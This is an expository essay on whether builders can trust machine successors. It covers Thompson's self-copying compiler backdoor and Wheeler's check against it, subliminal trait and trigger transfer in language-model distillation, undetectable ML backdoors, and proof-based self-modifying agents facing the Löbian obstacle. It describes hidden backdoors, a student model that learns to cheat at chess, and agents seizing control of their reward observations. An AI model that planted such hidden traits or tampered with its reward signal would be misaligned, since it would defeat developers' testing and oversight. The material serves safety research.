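The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles* (2026) is the closest thing SETI researchers have to an agreed set of rules. The Academy adopted its first declaration in 1989, and its SETI committee approved a shorter version in 2010. The current version, dated 1 June 2026, has eight principles. Under these principles, discoverers should seek independent confirmation of a signal, then promptly report it to the public, scientists and the United Nations, including any information content they have detected. They should also share their data and keep them in at least two repositories in different places. Garrett told Space.com in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI* that every dataset and line of analysis code will become public once a discovery is confirmed.

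None of the principles covers building a machine from a message or running a program found in one. The fourth comes closest, with a clause on the "safe, reliable, and resilient handling of data". Supercluster mentions this clause alongside Carrigan's proposals, but in context it is about preventing data loss. The fifth mentions "precautionary protocols", but for protecting the evidence, and the eighth calls for ethical standards that researchers have not yet written.

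The principles are also voluntary. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) explains that the drafting group chose not to ask institutions to sign them and treats them as the collective responsibility of the SETI community. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) said in a press release that the revision involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners. Roughly that many people were invited to comment on the August 2025 draft, and 30 of them responded to the main survey. A company or a defence ministry with its own antenna would have had no part in this process.

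Garrett, who led the drafting group, says supplementary guidance could cover how to handle rich messages. He suggests deciding whether a signal is confirmed separately from deciding how to handle its content. He also asks what evidence should support a claimed translation, but not who may decide to run a program.

The principles are much stricter about replies. Under the seventh, nobody should answer a confirmed signal until international consultations, through the United Nations and similar bodies, have considered whether to respond and what to say. Sagan's machine would arguably fall under this rule because it delivers five people to the senders, but a computer like the one in *A for Andromeda* would not, at least when its builders switched it on. A laboratory could therefore run the alien program without waiting for the consultations and still comply with the Declaration. If the laboratory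 gave the program access to a transmitter, the program might send a reply itself.

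## What a builder can pass on without anyone seeing it

Even when builders write the plans or choose the training material themselves, the machine they use to make the successor can add something that no reader of the plans would find. These builders may feel safer than engineers working from an alien message, who know that a stranger designed their machine. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained in 1984 how to make such an addition on purpose with a compiler. In 2025 researchers reported that language models can pass on traits in a comparable way when nobody intends it.

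### Thompson's compiler

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a language that people can read, such as C. A processor cannot run source code directly, so another program, called a compiler, translates it into an executable. An executable is a long string of numerical instructions that people can read only with great effort.

A compiler is itself a program that has to be compiled. Once a language has a working compiler, its programmers often write the next version in the same language and compile it with the current one. Each new compiler is then a successor that an earlier machine made from source code people can read.

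In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) gave a harmless example of what such plans can leave out. He wanted the C compiler to accept a new symbol for the vertical tab, a character whose numerical code is 11. The existing compiler did not recognise the symbol, so he wrote the number 11 into the compiler's source code and compiled it. After installing the new compiler, he could replace the 11 with the symbol, because the compiler now translated the symbol into 11. Every later version of the compiler would contain the number, though it no longer appeared in the source code. Thompson called this as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

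He then used the same trick to create a secret way into Unix by making two additions to the compiler. The first recognises the source code of the login program and makes the translated version accept an extra password that Thompson knows. On its own, anyone reading the compiler's source code would soon notice this addition. The second recognises the source code of the compiler itself and puts both additions into the new executable. Thompson compiled the altered source code once, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted the additions from the source.

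Someone who now reads the source code of the compiler and the login program will find nothing wrong with either. But compiling that clean source requires the altered compiler, which puts the additions back. The first altered compiler has the additions, and any compiler that has them passes them to the next one it compiles, so by induction every later generation has them too. Every visible part is still the original, unlike in Adams's novels, where the newcomers had to replace parts of the Earth's program to corrupt it.

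Testing is unlikely to expose the change, because the altered compiler translates almost every program correctly. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, compared an unaltered Lisp compiler with one that another researcher had altered using Thompson's method. Both translated a program for calculating factorials into identical instructions. They translated a login program differently, but a tester would find that difference only by thinking to try such a program.

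The chain can break by accident. If programmers rewrite the compiler so thoroughly that the second addition no longer recognises it, the next version will be clean. Wheeler points out that an attacker can reduce this risk by including many separate patterns for the compiler to look for.

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Almost nobody could follow that rule, which would apply to more than compilers. He noted that someone could hide the same kind of change in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, where it would be almost impossible to detect. Thompson got the idea from an Air Force study of Multics, an earlier operating system, and Wheeler traces it to a 1974 report by Paul Karger and Roger Schell.

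### Checking one compiler with another

The simplest check is to recompile the compiler from its source code and see whether the same executable comes out. This fails because an altered compiler reproduces itself exactly. Translating the source code with an unrelated compiler and comparing the two executables also fails, because even two unaltered compilers will turn the same source code into different instructions.

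Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, combines the two. The programmer Henry Spencer had sketched it in a short 1998 posting. In the simplest case, a supplier claims to have compiled a compiler with itself, and a tester has a second compiler from somewhere else.

1. The tester uses the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. This produces a new compiler, whose instructions will differ from the suspect's.

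2. The tester uses the new compiler to translate the same source code again.

3. The tester compares the result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

The first step leaves out Thompson's additions, because the second compiler does not insert them. The second step makes the comparison possible. If the suspect compiler has no such additions, it and the new compiler are two translations of the same source code. One may run faster, but both behave as the source code specifies, so they produce identical output from identical input. In Wheeler's example, two compilers translate a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2 into different instructions, but both translations print 4.

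If the supplier used an older version of the compiler instead, the tester translates the older version's source code in the first step.

Wheeler proved in formal logic that a match means the executable corresponds to its source code, if certain assumptions hold. For example, the second compiler must interpret the language as the source code requires. He also proved that an honest compiler will match if it always gives the same output for the same input and some further conditions hold.

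Wheeler's method exposed the altered Lisp compiler. He also tried it on GCC, a large and widely used C compiler, with an Intel compiler as the second one. The GCC results did not match at first. One reason was that GCC stored the name of the folder it was built in. Another, which took a long time to find, was that the build procedure copied one component from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it, contrary to GCC's documentation. Neither fault was malicious, and after Wheeler corrected them the two versions were identical. A mismatch therefore shows only that at least one of the method's assumptions is false, and finding out which can be slow.

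A match does not show that the compiler is harmless, because the source code may itself contain something malicious. But people can now look for it by reading the source code, provided they read all of it. Wheeler describes an attacker who puts a self-copying change into the source code of version two and removes it from version three. If version two compiled version three, the compiled version three still contains the change, and someone who read only the source code of versions one and three would miss it. He recommends repeating the check on every release before using it to compile another.

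### How far to trust the second compiler

The tester now has to trust the second compiler instead of the first, but Wheeler argues that this compiler needs very little trust. It may be slow or full of bugs, and may even contain malicious code, as long as none of this affects the two translations. To escape detection, an attacker would have to guess which second compiler the tester was going to use, and alter both compilers so that they had exactly the same effect. A cautious tester could write the second compiler and keep it secret.

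John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in an experiment that programs written separately to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs, which appears to count against relying on a second program. AI researchers with similar training could have the same problem. Wheeler answers that a self-copying alteration takes clever programming, so two teams are unlikely to produce the same one by accident. This is convincing for sabotage but less so for ordinary mistakes. He accepts that the check would miss an error if both compilers mistranslated the source code in the same way. When nobody has proved the second compiler sound, he considers a match closer to a legal proof than a mathematical one, and repeating the check with other compilers strengthens the evidence.

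### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Developers often make smaller or cheaper language models by distillation, which means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that students can acquire their teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits. They named the effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026.

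Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They gave the teacher a trait through a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation), for example by telling it that it loves pandas and thinks about them all the time. They then asked the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. Next they trained a fresh copy of the original model, without the system prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining replies and asked this student to name its favourite animal.

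For comparison, the researchers trained a second student the same way on numbers from a teacher without the special instruction. This control matters because training on thousands of lists of numbers might change a model's answers about animals regardless of the teacher's preferences.

The effect appeared clearly in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and extended beyond animals. When the trait was a liking for Donald Trump, the control student mentioned him in about 0.06% of its replies and the other student in about 78%. Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple statistical classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from those of the control teacher. Given one sequence of each kind, it would have picked the right one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more powerful method might do better, but a person reading the lists would have little chance of detecting the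 teacher's love of pandas.

Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. Only about half of the Qwen students' replies in the animal experiments were valid, compared with 99% for the controls, so the training had also disturbed how they answered. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral.

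### Why a shared starting point matters

In the original experiments, a preference for owls passed between models with the same starting point but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A miniature model shows why the starting point might matter.

Suppose a model has two adjustable parameters, *a* and *b*, which both start at zero. Its liking for owls equals *a*, and when someone asks it for a number, it writes *a* + *b*. The teacher's developers raise *a* to 0.1, so the teacher now writes 0.1. A student starts with both parameters at zero and learns to write 0.1 too. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each parameter in proportion to its effect on the error. Because *a* and *b* have equal effects, both rise to 0.05. The student has acquired half of the teacher's liking for owls without seeing anything about owls. If that liking had depended on a third parameter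 that did not affect the output, the student could have copied the teacher's output perfectly without coming to like owls.

Cloud and colleagues offered a theorem that extends this reasoning to large networks. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise it as showing that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial weights in a direction aligned with the teacher. If a small amount of training changes the teacher's weights by Δ, its outputs change by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how strongly each weight affects each output. A student that learns to match those outputs by gradient descent first changes its weights in proportion to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The dot product of the two weight changes, which is positive when they point partly the same way, is proportional to ‖*J*Δ‖² and so cannot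 be negative. Whatever the prompts are about, the student therefore moves partly towards the teacher, or does not move at all if the teacher's outputs on those prompts have not changed.

The theorem assumes small changes and a student that sees the teacher's full outputs, but in most of the experiments the student takes many steps and sees only the numbers the teacher wrote. The theorem helps explain the transfer, but it predicts only the direction of the change, not its strength, and it cannot account for the students whose preference for elephants fell.

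It also does not show that a shared start is necessary. Tang and colleagues tested this with small models whose makers had published several versions, with different initial weights or training data. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students named the target animal with a higher probability than any control student did, with a median gain among them of 35 percentage points. When the initial weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between two model families, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. Transfer is usually much weaker without a shared start, but a builder cannot count on it being weak, because the largest gain between models with different initial weights and data order was 61 points. Tang and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families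 through ordinary filtered text, which can carry more meaning than numbers.

### When the effect disappears

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA makes training less expensive by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. They found that transfer was strongest when this set was of intermediate size, and that it vanished when they trained all of the model's weights. Tang and colleagues later obtained transfer while training all the weights of a much smaller model. Both results may be right for the models tested, but the later one rules out the general claim in the earlier paper's title.

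Nief and colleagues also found that the trait usually showed up only when the system prompt in the test matched the one in training. In one experiment, they trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT. Under the same prompt, 97.9% of the students' replies contained "wolf". With no prompt the figure was 13%, and under Qwen's normal prompt it was 0.9%, well below the original model's 8.9%. A tester who used the normal prompt would have concluded that the students had no special preference for wolves.

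Cleaning the data does not reliably fix the problem either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. It explains this by comparing the teacher to a random network, in which small changes scramble the connection between trait and output. But Tang and colleagues found that in some models much of the signal lies in how often each number appears. They counted the first numbers in a biased teacher's replies, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These lists preserved 40–92% of the transfer in one family of models and 5–36% in another. Shuffling the numbers within a list would not change those frequencies.

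In a second set of experiments by the same team, the student wrote the training text, and the teacher only supplied the probability it would have given to each possible next word. The teacher's preferences still passed to the student, even though the researchers had screened the text for the animal and related words. Someone inspecting the text would have to examine the probabilities as well.

### Skills, triggers and cheating

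A liking for owls is harmless, and a developer could produce it more easily with a one-line instruction. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) asked whether more complicated traits can pass through unrelated data from one model to another with the same starting point.

Researchers trained a teacher model to count letters in lists of words, raising its accuracy from 27.3% to over 95%. A student model then learned from the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, after the researchers had removed anything about counting or spelling. The student's counting accuracy rose to 44.1%, while a control student that learned from the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%. When the researchers trained only one kind of layer in both models, the student reached 59.8%.

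Next they trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student was trained only on numbers, but later answered 23.5% of prompts with women's names in French, and none of those with men's names. A developer who tested the student only with men's names would not have noticed this behavior.

The last experiment comes closest to a safety problem. The models played chess against a program they could beat only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. The researchers adjusted a teacher's internal activity until it tried to cheat in every game. A student trained on that teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Control students, trained by teachers with no adjustment or a random one, tried to cheat in at most 7.3%.

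These experiments show that such transfer can happen, but not how often it would happen in ordinary development. The students always fell short of their teachers, and some of the results depended on giving the student the teacher's probabilities as well as its words. In one task, predicting the outputs of a small random network, a student trained only on the words learned to format its answers correctly but not to predict the outputs. Cheating at chess is a narrow stand-in for the hidden loyalties and scheming that worry Dubiński and colleagues.

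### Why Wheeler's remedy does not carry over

Wheeler's check relies on exact equality, since two untampered translations of a compiler's source code must behave identically. Language models lack this property because untampered training runs that start from different random weights will produce models with different weights and somewhat different answers. A difference between two such models is therefore no sign of a hidden trait.

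Suppose a developer recorded every random choice and repeated the training exactly. If this produced the same student, it would prove that the student came from the stated data and starting model. For a compiler, this kind of result is valuable because people can then read the source code and find anything malicious in it. It would be much less useful for subliminal learning, because the student's training data consists entirely of the teacher's numbers, and reading them doesn't reveal the teacher's preference for pandas.

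Wheeler's use of an unrelated machine does carry over. A developer can choose a teacher from a different model family, which will usually weaken the transfer. But Tang and colleagues show that this does not always work, and the other family may have unwanted traits of its own.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can alter certain simple classifiers so that anyone with a secret key can change the result for any input by adjusting the input slightly. It also proves that no efficient test can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one, even with access to all its weights and training data. Both results assume that certain mathematical problems, including some about lattices, are too hard for any efficient algorithm. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by two of the same researchers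 and two colleagues, shows that a user can sometimes neutralise such an alteration without detecting it, but its proofs cover only restricted cases, such as data that nearly follow a linear or polynomial function, and the paper calls its evidence preliminary.

Thompson's change survives because he designed it to copy itself. Subliminal learning has no such mechanism, so the trait may fade. In the best letter-counting result, the student gained about 48% of what the teacher had gained. If every generation passed on half of what it received, about 3% would be left after five. A trait could last much longer if it also influenced how a model trained its successor, as the second addition to Thompson's compiler influences the next compiler.

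Tang and colleagues found that testing a teacher for unwanted traits before using it can mislead developers about what it will pass on. They trained two teachers to like bears, one on documents that stated the preference at the beginning and the other on documents that stated it at the end. The teachers were about equally biased, but the one whose documents began with the preference passed on much less of it. They conclude that a developer needs to examine the data a teacher learned from as well as how it behaves. If an earlier model wrote that data, the developer would have to examine that model's training too.

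## An agent that builds only what it can prove safe

A builder who cannot rely on reading a successor's plans or testing the result could require a proof instead. Under the strictest version of this policy, a machine builds a successor or rewrites itself only after proving that the new machine will serve the same goal. A proof would cover even the cases that no tester would think to try, such as the login program in Thompson's example.

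### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that follows a policy of this kind. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formula can refer to itself. The program starts with two parts. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs about possible rewrites of the whole program, including the search itself.

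The machine's goal takes the form of a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at time step *t*, *T* is the last step of the machine's life, and E is the expected value, given the current state of the machine and its environment. The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

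*u*(switch to the rewrite now) > *u*(keep searching).

When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the rewrite.

The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the rewards, the goal and whatever the designers know about the environment. Only six instructions can alter a proof, for example by adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so the searcher cannot insert an invalid step.

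Some rewrites would be easy to justify. Suppose one doubles the speed of a subroutine in the searcher. The machine only has to prove that the speed-up is worth the short time the switch takes. It doesn't need to calculate how much reward it will earn with or without the switch.

Schmidhuber proves that this rule does not make the machine settle for the first improvement it finds, which could leave it stuck with a mediocre design. The value of continuing to search includes any better rewrites that the searcher might find later, so the machine switches only if switching now is worth more than waiting for them. His assumption that the axioms are consistent is not quite enough, because consistent axioms can still be false. A machine with a false axiom about its hardware might prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

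The initial search can also be extremely slow. It tries out programs that write proofs, giving longer programs a smaller share of the time. With ten possible instructions, a program of twenty instructions gets a share of one in 10²⁰. If that program needed a thousand steps to write its proof, a computer performing a billion steps a second would take more than three million years to finish it. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in the limited sense that this slowdown does not grow with the difficulty of the task. The machine can replace the searcher with a faster one, but only after the original searcher finds a proof that the machine should do so.

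Even with unlimited time, the machine would miss some improvements. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, and "this rewrite is an improvement" may be one of them. Schmidhuber is not worried by this because he thinks people can't do much either when no proof exists. But people often adopt improvements without proof by trying them out, and a machine that follows the strict policy gives up all of those gains.

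### Reasoning about a smarter successor

A builder can easily judge a faster subroutine that gives the same results as the old one, but a more capable successor will do things its builder would not have thought of. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argue that a builder cannot work out what its successor would do in every situation, because then the successor would not be any smarter than the builder. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had called this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. However, a patient builder could in theory work through every step of a successor that was merely faster, though it would then lose the benefit of the extra speed.

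The builder must therefore judge the successor in general terms. In his 2016 online encyclopedia entry *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but the way it searched gave them good reason to believe it was trying to win and would be good at it.

Soares and Fallenstein, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. In the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they argue that the usual model of a rational agent, one that maximises expected utility, fails to capture it. Such an agent would normally find its best move by working backwards from the end, first deciding what to do in every later situation, and so would make all of its successor's decisions itself. Fallenstein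 and Soares instead studied agents that prove general statements about their successors, while granting that real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs.

Engineers already prove general statements about simple machines. Soares and Fallenstein think existing methods could verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. They think verifying an AI that commands a whole war is a different problem, because it would have far more freedom to devise strategies nobody expected.

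### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried to give a precise specification of a proof-based builder. The announcement of their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. A small example shows why the simplest version of this idea fails.

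Suppose a machine controls the gates of a dam, and its goal *G* is that the reservoir never overflows. It reasons in a formal system *T*, a set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for arithmetic. It performs an action *b* only after proving in *T* that *b* leads to *G*. It now plans to hand control of the dam to a faster machine that follows the same rule.

1. The builder reads the successor's code and proves that the successor performs an action only after proving in *T* that the action leads to *G*.

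2. The builder cannot predict the successor's actions, so it has to show that every action the successor might perform leads to *G*.

3. Suppose that the successor performs *b*. Then, by step 1, *T* proves that *b* leads to *G*.

4. To conclude that *b* really does lead to *G*, the builder needs one more premise: if *T* proves that *b* leads to *G*, then *b* leads to *G*.

The premise looks harmless, since the builder relies on *T* for everything it does. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes it unusable. Write *T* ⊢ φ for "*T* proves φ", and □φ for the same claim expressed in *T*'s own language, in which statements about proofs take the form of statements about numbers. Löb's theorem is:

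If *T* ⊢ □φ → φ, then *T* ⊢ φ.

*T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ itself. Let φ be the statement that *b* leads to *G*. The builder needs this conditional for every action *b* that the successor might consider, so *T* would have to prove that all of those actions lead to *G*, including keeping every gate shut during a flood. The builder's rule would then approve anything. It would be even worse if the builder assumed that *T* was right about everything, and not only about the dam, because φ could then be 0 = 1, and *T* would prove it.

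Löb's short proof uses Gödel's methods to construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if *T* proves ψ, then φ".

1. Suppose that *T* proves ψ. Then *T* also proves "if *T* proves ψ, then φ", because the two are equivalent.

2. Whenever *T* proves a statement, it can also prove that it has done so. So *T* proves "*T* proves ψ", and together with step 1 this means that *T* proves φ.

3. *T* is strong enough to carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so *T* ⊢ □ψ → □φ.

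4. The theorem starts from the assumption that *T* ⊢ □φ → φ. Combining this with step 3 gives *T* ⊢ □ψ → φ.

5. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so *T* proves ψ. By steps 1 and 2, it therefore proves φ.

A builder can still accept a proof it has seen, because it can check each line and adopt the conclusion. The obstacle arises because the builder cannot predict its successor and so has to approve proofs that nobody has written yet. Giving the successor a system that extends *T* doesn't help, because such a system proves everything that *T* proves, so trusting it means trusting *T*.

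### A chain of weaker successors

The builder can trust a system weaker than its own. Let *T*₀ be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the axiom "if *T*₀ proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ. *T*₂ is built from *T*₁ in the same way, and *T*₃ from *T*₂.

A dam machine that reasons in *T*₃ can approve a successor that reasons in *T*₂, because *T*₃ includes the premise missing from the earlier argument as an axiom. That successor can approve one that uses *T*₁, which can approve one that uses *T*₀. The machine with *T*₀ can run the dam, but it cannot approve a replacement this way. It could still build a float valve, because it can verify what the valve does without trusting any proofs from it.

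Starting with *T*₁₀₀ would allow a hundred handovers instead of three. The builder could also use a system that contains *T*₀, *T*₁, *T*₂ and all the rest, and then approve a successor at any level. But it would have to pick a level, say the millionth, and the line of successors would end at most a million handovers after that. Logicians can define even stronger systems, but every chain that steps down through them is finite.

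Each successor can also prove less than the machine that built it. For example, *T*₁ proves that *T*₀ is consistent, but *T*₀ does not. Few decisions about a dam would depend on such a statement, and the later machines could still be faster and have more memory. The bigger drawback is that the chain must end, whereas Good's intelligence explosion has no such limit.

### Ways round the obstacle

MIRI held a workshop on the problem, and the summary *Vingean Reflection* compares several designs. One of them, Marcello's Waterfall, uses an endless chain of systems in which each trusts the next, so the line of successors never has to stop, but it is vulnerable to the procrastination paradox.

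Suppose the dam needs repair and the machine's goal is to have it repaired on some day, no matter which. On Monday the machine reasons that Tuesday's machine will act only if it has proved that the repair will happen, and that whatever Tuesday's machine proves is true. Monday's machine concludes that the repair will happen even if it leaves the work for later. Tuesday's machine reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and this repeats every day, so the dam is never repaired.

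A modified waterfall and a design called model polymorphism avoid both the obstacle and the paradox. But agents that can trust their successors may still be unable to trust themselves. An agent with a strict safety requirement may want to destroy itself because it cannot prove that it will be safe in the future. The summary calls this the AI suicide problem. Waterfall agents avoid it only by rewriting themselves slightly every time they examine their own code. An agent that uses model polymorphism can leave its code unchanged, but it trusts a copy of itself only on future decisions, not on the one it currently faces.

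Memory causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent proves a difficult statement, runs out of storage and writes the result in a notebook. A week later it reads the entry and concludes that it once proved the statement. Because of Löb's theorem, it cannot conclude from this that the statement is true. The logician Nik Weaver suggested letting the agent act on a statement if it has proved that it proved the statement, or proved that it proved that it proved the statement, and so on. This solves the memory problem but does not remove the original obstacle.

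The workshop participants also wanted an agent to be able to save time by watching a copy of itself in the same situation and copying its action. A commenter objected that someone could then tell the agent that it was about to perform some action. The agent performs only safe actions, so it would conclude that this one was safe and perform it, whatever it was. The commenter proposed requiring that some version of the agent has checked the action, and the summary now includes a similar condition. The lack of such a check also causes the procrastination paradox, in which every machine relies on a later one and none does the work.

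### Accepting a high probability instead of a proof

A builder that settled for a high probability of safety instead of proof might escape Löb's theorem. Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the obstacles carried over to the first probabilistic logics. However, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their design in their successors, but the paper sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

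*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes reasoners called logical inductors, which have a precise form of probabilistic self-trust. They assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. For example, the 87,653rd digit of π is fixed, but someone who has not calculated it should put the chance that it is a 7 at about 10%.

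Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. At a probability of 10%, the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 10 cents. Roughly, a reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy with limited losses can make unlimited profits from its prices. If a fast program could spot a pattern that the prices ignored, a trader could use it to make money indefinitely, so the prices must come to reflect the pattern. The team proved that a computer program can meet this standard.

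According to *Logical Induction* (2016), a longer paper by the same team, such a reasoner also trusts its own later beliefs. Suppose someone asks it how likely a statement is, given that on some future day it will consider the statement more than 95% likely. It will answer at least 95%, even if it now thinks the statement improbable.

A self-referring sentence such as "on that future day, this sentence will have a probability below 50%" could still cause trouble. If the reasoner supposes that the later probability will be exactly 50%, the sentence is false, so the reasoner now considers it very unlikely despite its later belief. If it supposes only that the later probability will be extremely close to 50%, it now gives the sentence a probability of roughly 50%. The paradox depends on an exact boundary, so the reasoner can avoid it by trusting its later probabilities only approximately.

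This kind of trust is much weaker than a proof. The result holds in the long run, with no date by which the reasoner's answers will be reliable. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. The result covers only the same reasoner's later beliefs about statements in a formal language, so it does not show that a successor with a different design can be trusted to run a dam.

Small risks also add up over many handovers, as the small yearly risk of escape did for the AI confined on the Moon. To keep the total risk over a million handovers below 1%, the builder would have to limit the risk of each one to about one in a hundred million. Few kinds of evidence short of a proof could support that much confidence.

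### Self-modifications that carry proofs

The computer scientist Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes a way to get proofs without requiring a builder to trust its successor's reasoning in advance. Every proposed change to a system comes with a proof, and a small trusted program, called the gate, checks the proof before admitting the change. Nobody has to trust the proposer, which may be a person, a language model or a search program.

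Earlier self-modifying systems lacked such a gate. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko used rules of thumb to produce new ones, but nothing guaranteed that the new rules were sound. Amin writes that the field retreated to safer, more limited techniques. She thinks the idea is worth revisiting because proof checking is becoming practical at scale and language models can write proofs for the changes they suggest.

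Her example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. In its language, (+ 1 2) means "apply + to 1 and 2" and gives 3. The expression (2 3 4) would ordinarily mean nothing, because 2 is not a function. One proposed change would make a number in that position mean "multiply by this number", so (2 3 4) would give 24. The gate requires a proof that the change is a conservative extension, meaning that it adds new behaviour without altering the old. This proposal has such a proof, so the gate accepts it, and (+ 1 2) still gives 3. Another proposal would double every numerical result. Because (+ 1 2) would then give 6, no such proof exists, and the gate rejects the change.

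The gate avoids the Löbian obstacle because it never has to accept a proof without checking it. Its guarantee also covers a whole series of changes, because if each one preserves the behaviour before it, a thousand in a row preserve the original behaviour.

This works as long as every later change has to pass the gate, so the system never becomes fully independent of its original checker. Amin lets the system change the gate's criteria, but only through another gate one level up, and the program that checks the proofs stays in place. A builder could safely swap that program for a faster one that accepts exactly the same proofs. But to prove that everything the new checker accepts is true, it would need a stronger proof system than the checker's, for the same reason as the machine at the dam. Amin lists the theory of repeated self-modification among her open questions.

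Conservative extension is also an unusually convenient property to prove. It suits an interpreter whose old behaviour everyone wants to keep. But the builder of a more capable successor usually wants some old behaviour to change, and must then specify exactly which changes would be acceptable.

### What a proof leaves out

As with Wiener's war game, a proof that a successor serves a goal covers only the goal as written. In one of Schmidhuber's example axioms, the machine's total reward rises by 3 whenever two bits of its memory, which only outside inputs can change, are both 1. The designers would presumably mean the bits to report good work, but the axiom defines the reward only in terms of the bits. If the machine found a way to make its sensors send that signal constantly, it could correctly prove that doing so increased its utility. Soares and Fallenstein expect that the agents scoring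 very well on a measure based on their own observations will be those that seize control of the observations. Successors that faithfully served the goal would inherit this flaw.

The proof also depends on the axioms about the world being true. Suppose the dam's axioms set the maximum possible inflow at the highest figure in a century of records. The machine might then prove that the reservoir will never overflow, but a larger flood could still overflow it. Similarly, if someone had hidden one of Thompson's additions in the processor's microcode, the hardware axioms would be false. The successor could then let in anyone with the secret password, even if every step of the proof was valid.

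More proof-checking would not reveal either error, because a proof checker takes the axioms as given. People can test the axioms against measurements, but they cannot prove them that way. The strict policy therefore reduces what a builder has to take on trust but does not eliminate it.

Refusing to build without a proof can also be unsafe. If a Gödel machine finds no proof, it keeps running its existing program. That is sensible if the program works well, but an ageing controller at the dam may be more dangerous than an unproved replacement. An agent that demanded the same standard of proof for doing nothing might be unable to justify any option, as in the AI suicide problem.

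### Whether the obstacle matters for learned systems

Language models and other learned systems do not normally choose their actions by proving theorems. People don't either, and they routinely make plans that depend on their later judgement without proving it will be sound. On this view, the Löbian obstacle affects only a type of agent that nobody is building.

Soares and Fallenstein anticipated the objection. They replied that engineers already use formal methods when they need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software. An AI system might need something similar before making a dangerous change to itself, they argued, even if it did most of its reasoning in other ways. They also pointed to obstacles that remained in early probabilistic logics. When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's work in 2016, one reviewer understood MIRI to believe that good practical reasoning would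 resemble logic closely enough to face the same obstacles. MIRI answered that this did not quite capture its view.

Logical induction has since weakened the claim that the obstacle carries over, because it shows that a reasoner can trust its later beliefs without contradiction if it accepts a little uncertainty. The argument from reliability is stronger, because a long line of successors requires very high confidence in each handover, and avoiding contradiction doesn't provide that confidence. A logical inductor becomes reliable by making predictions about an endless series of statements, many of which it later sees proved or refuted. A developer who has built five generations of AI systems has very little experience of that kind.

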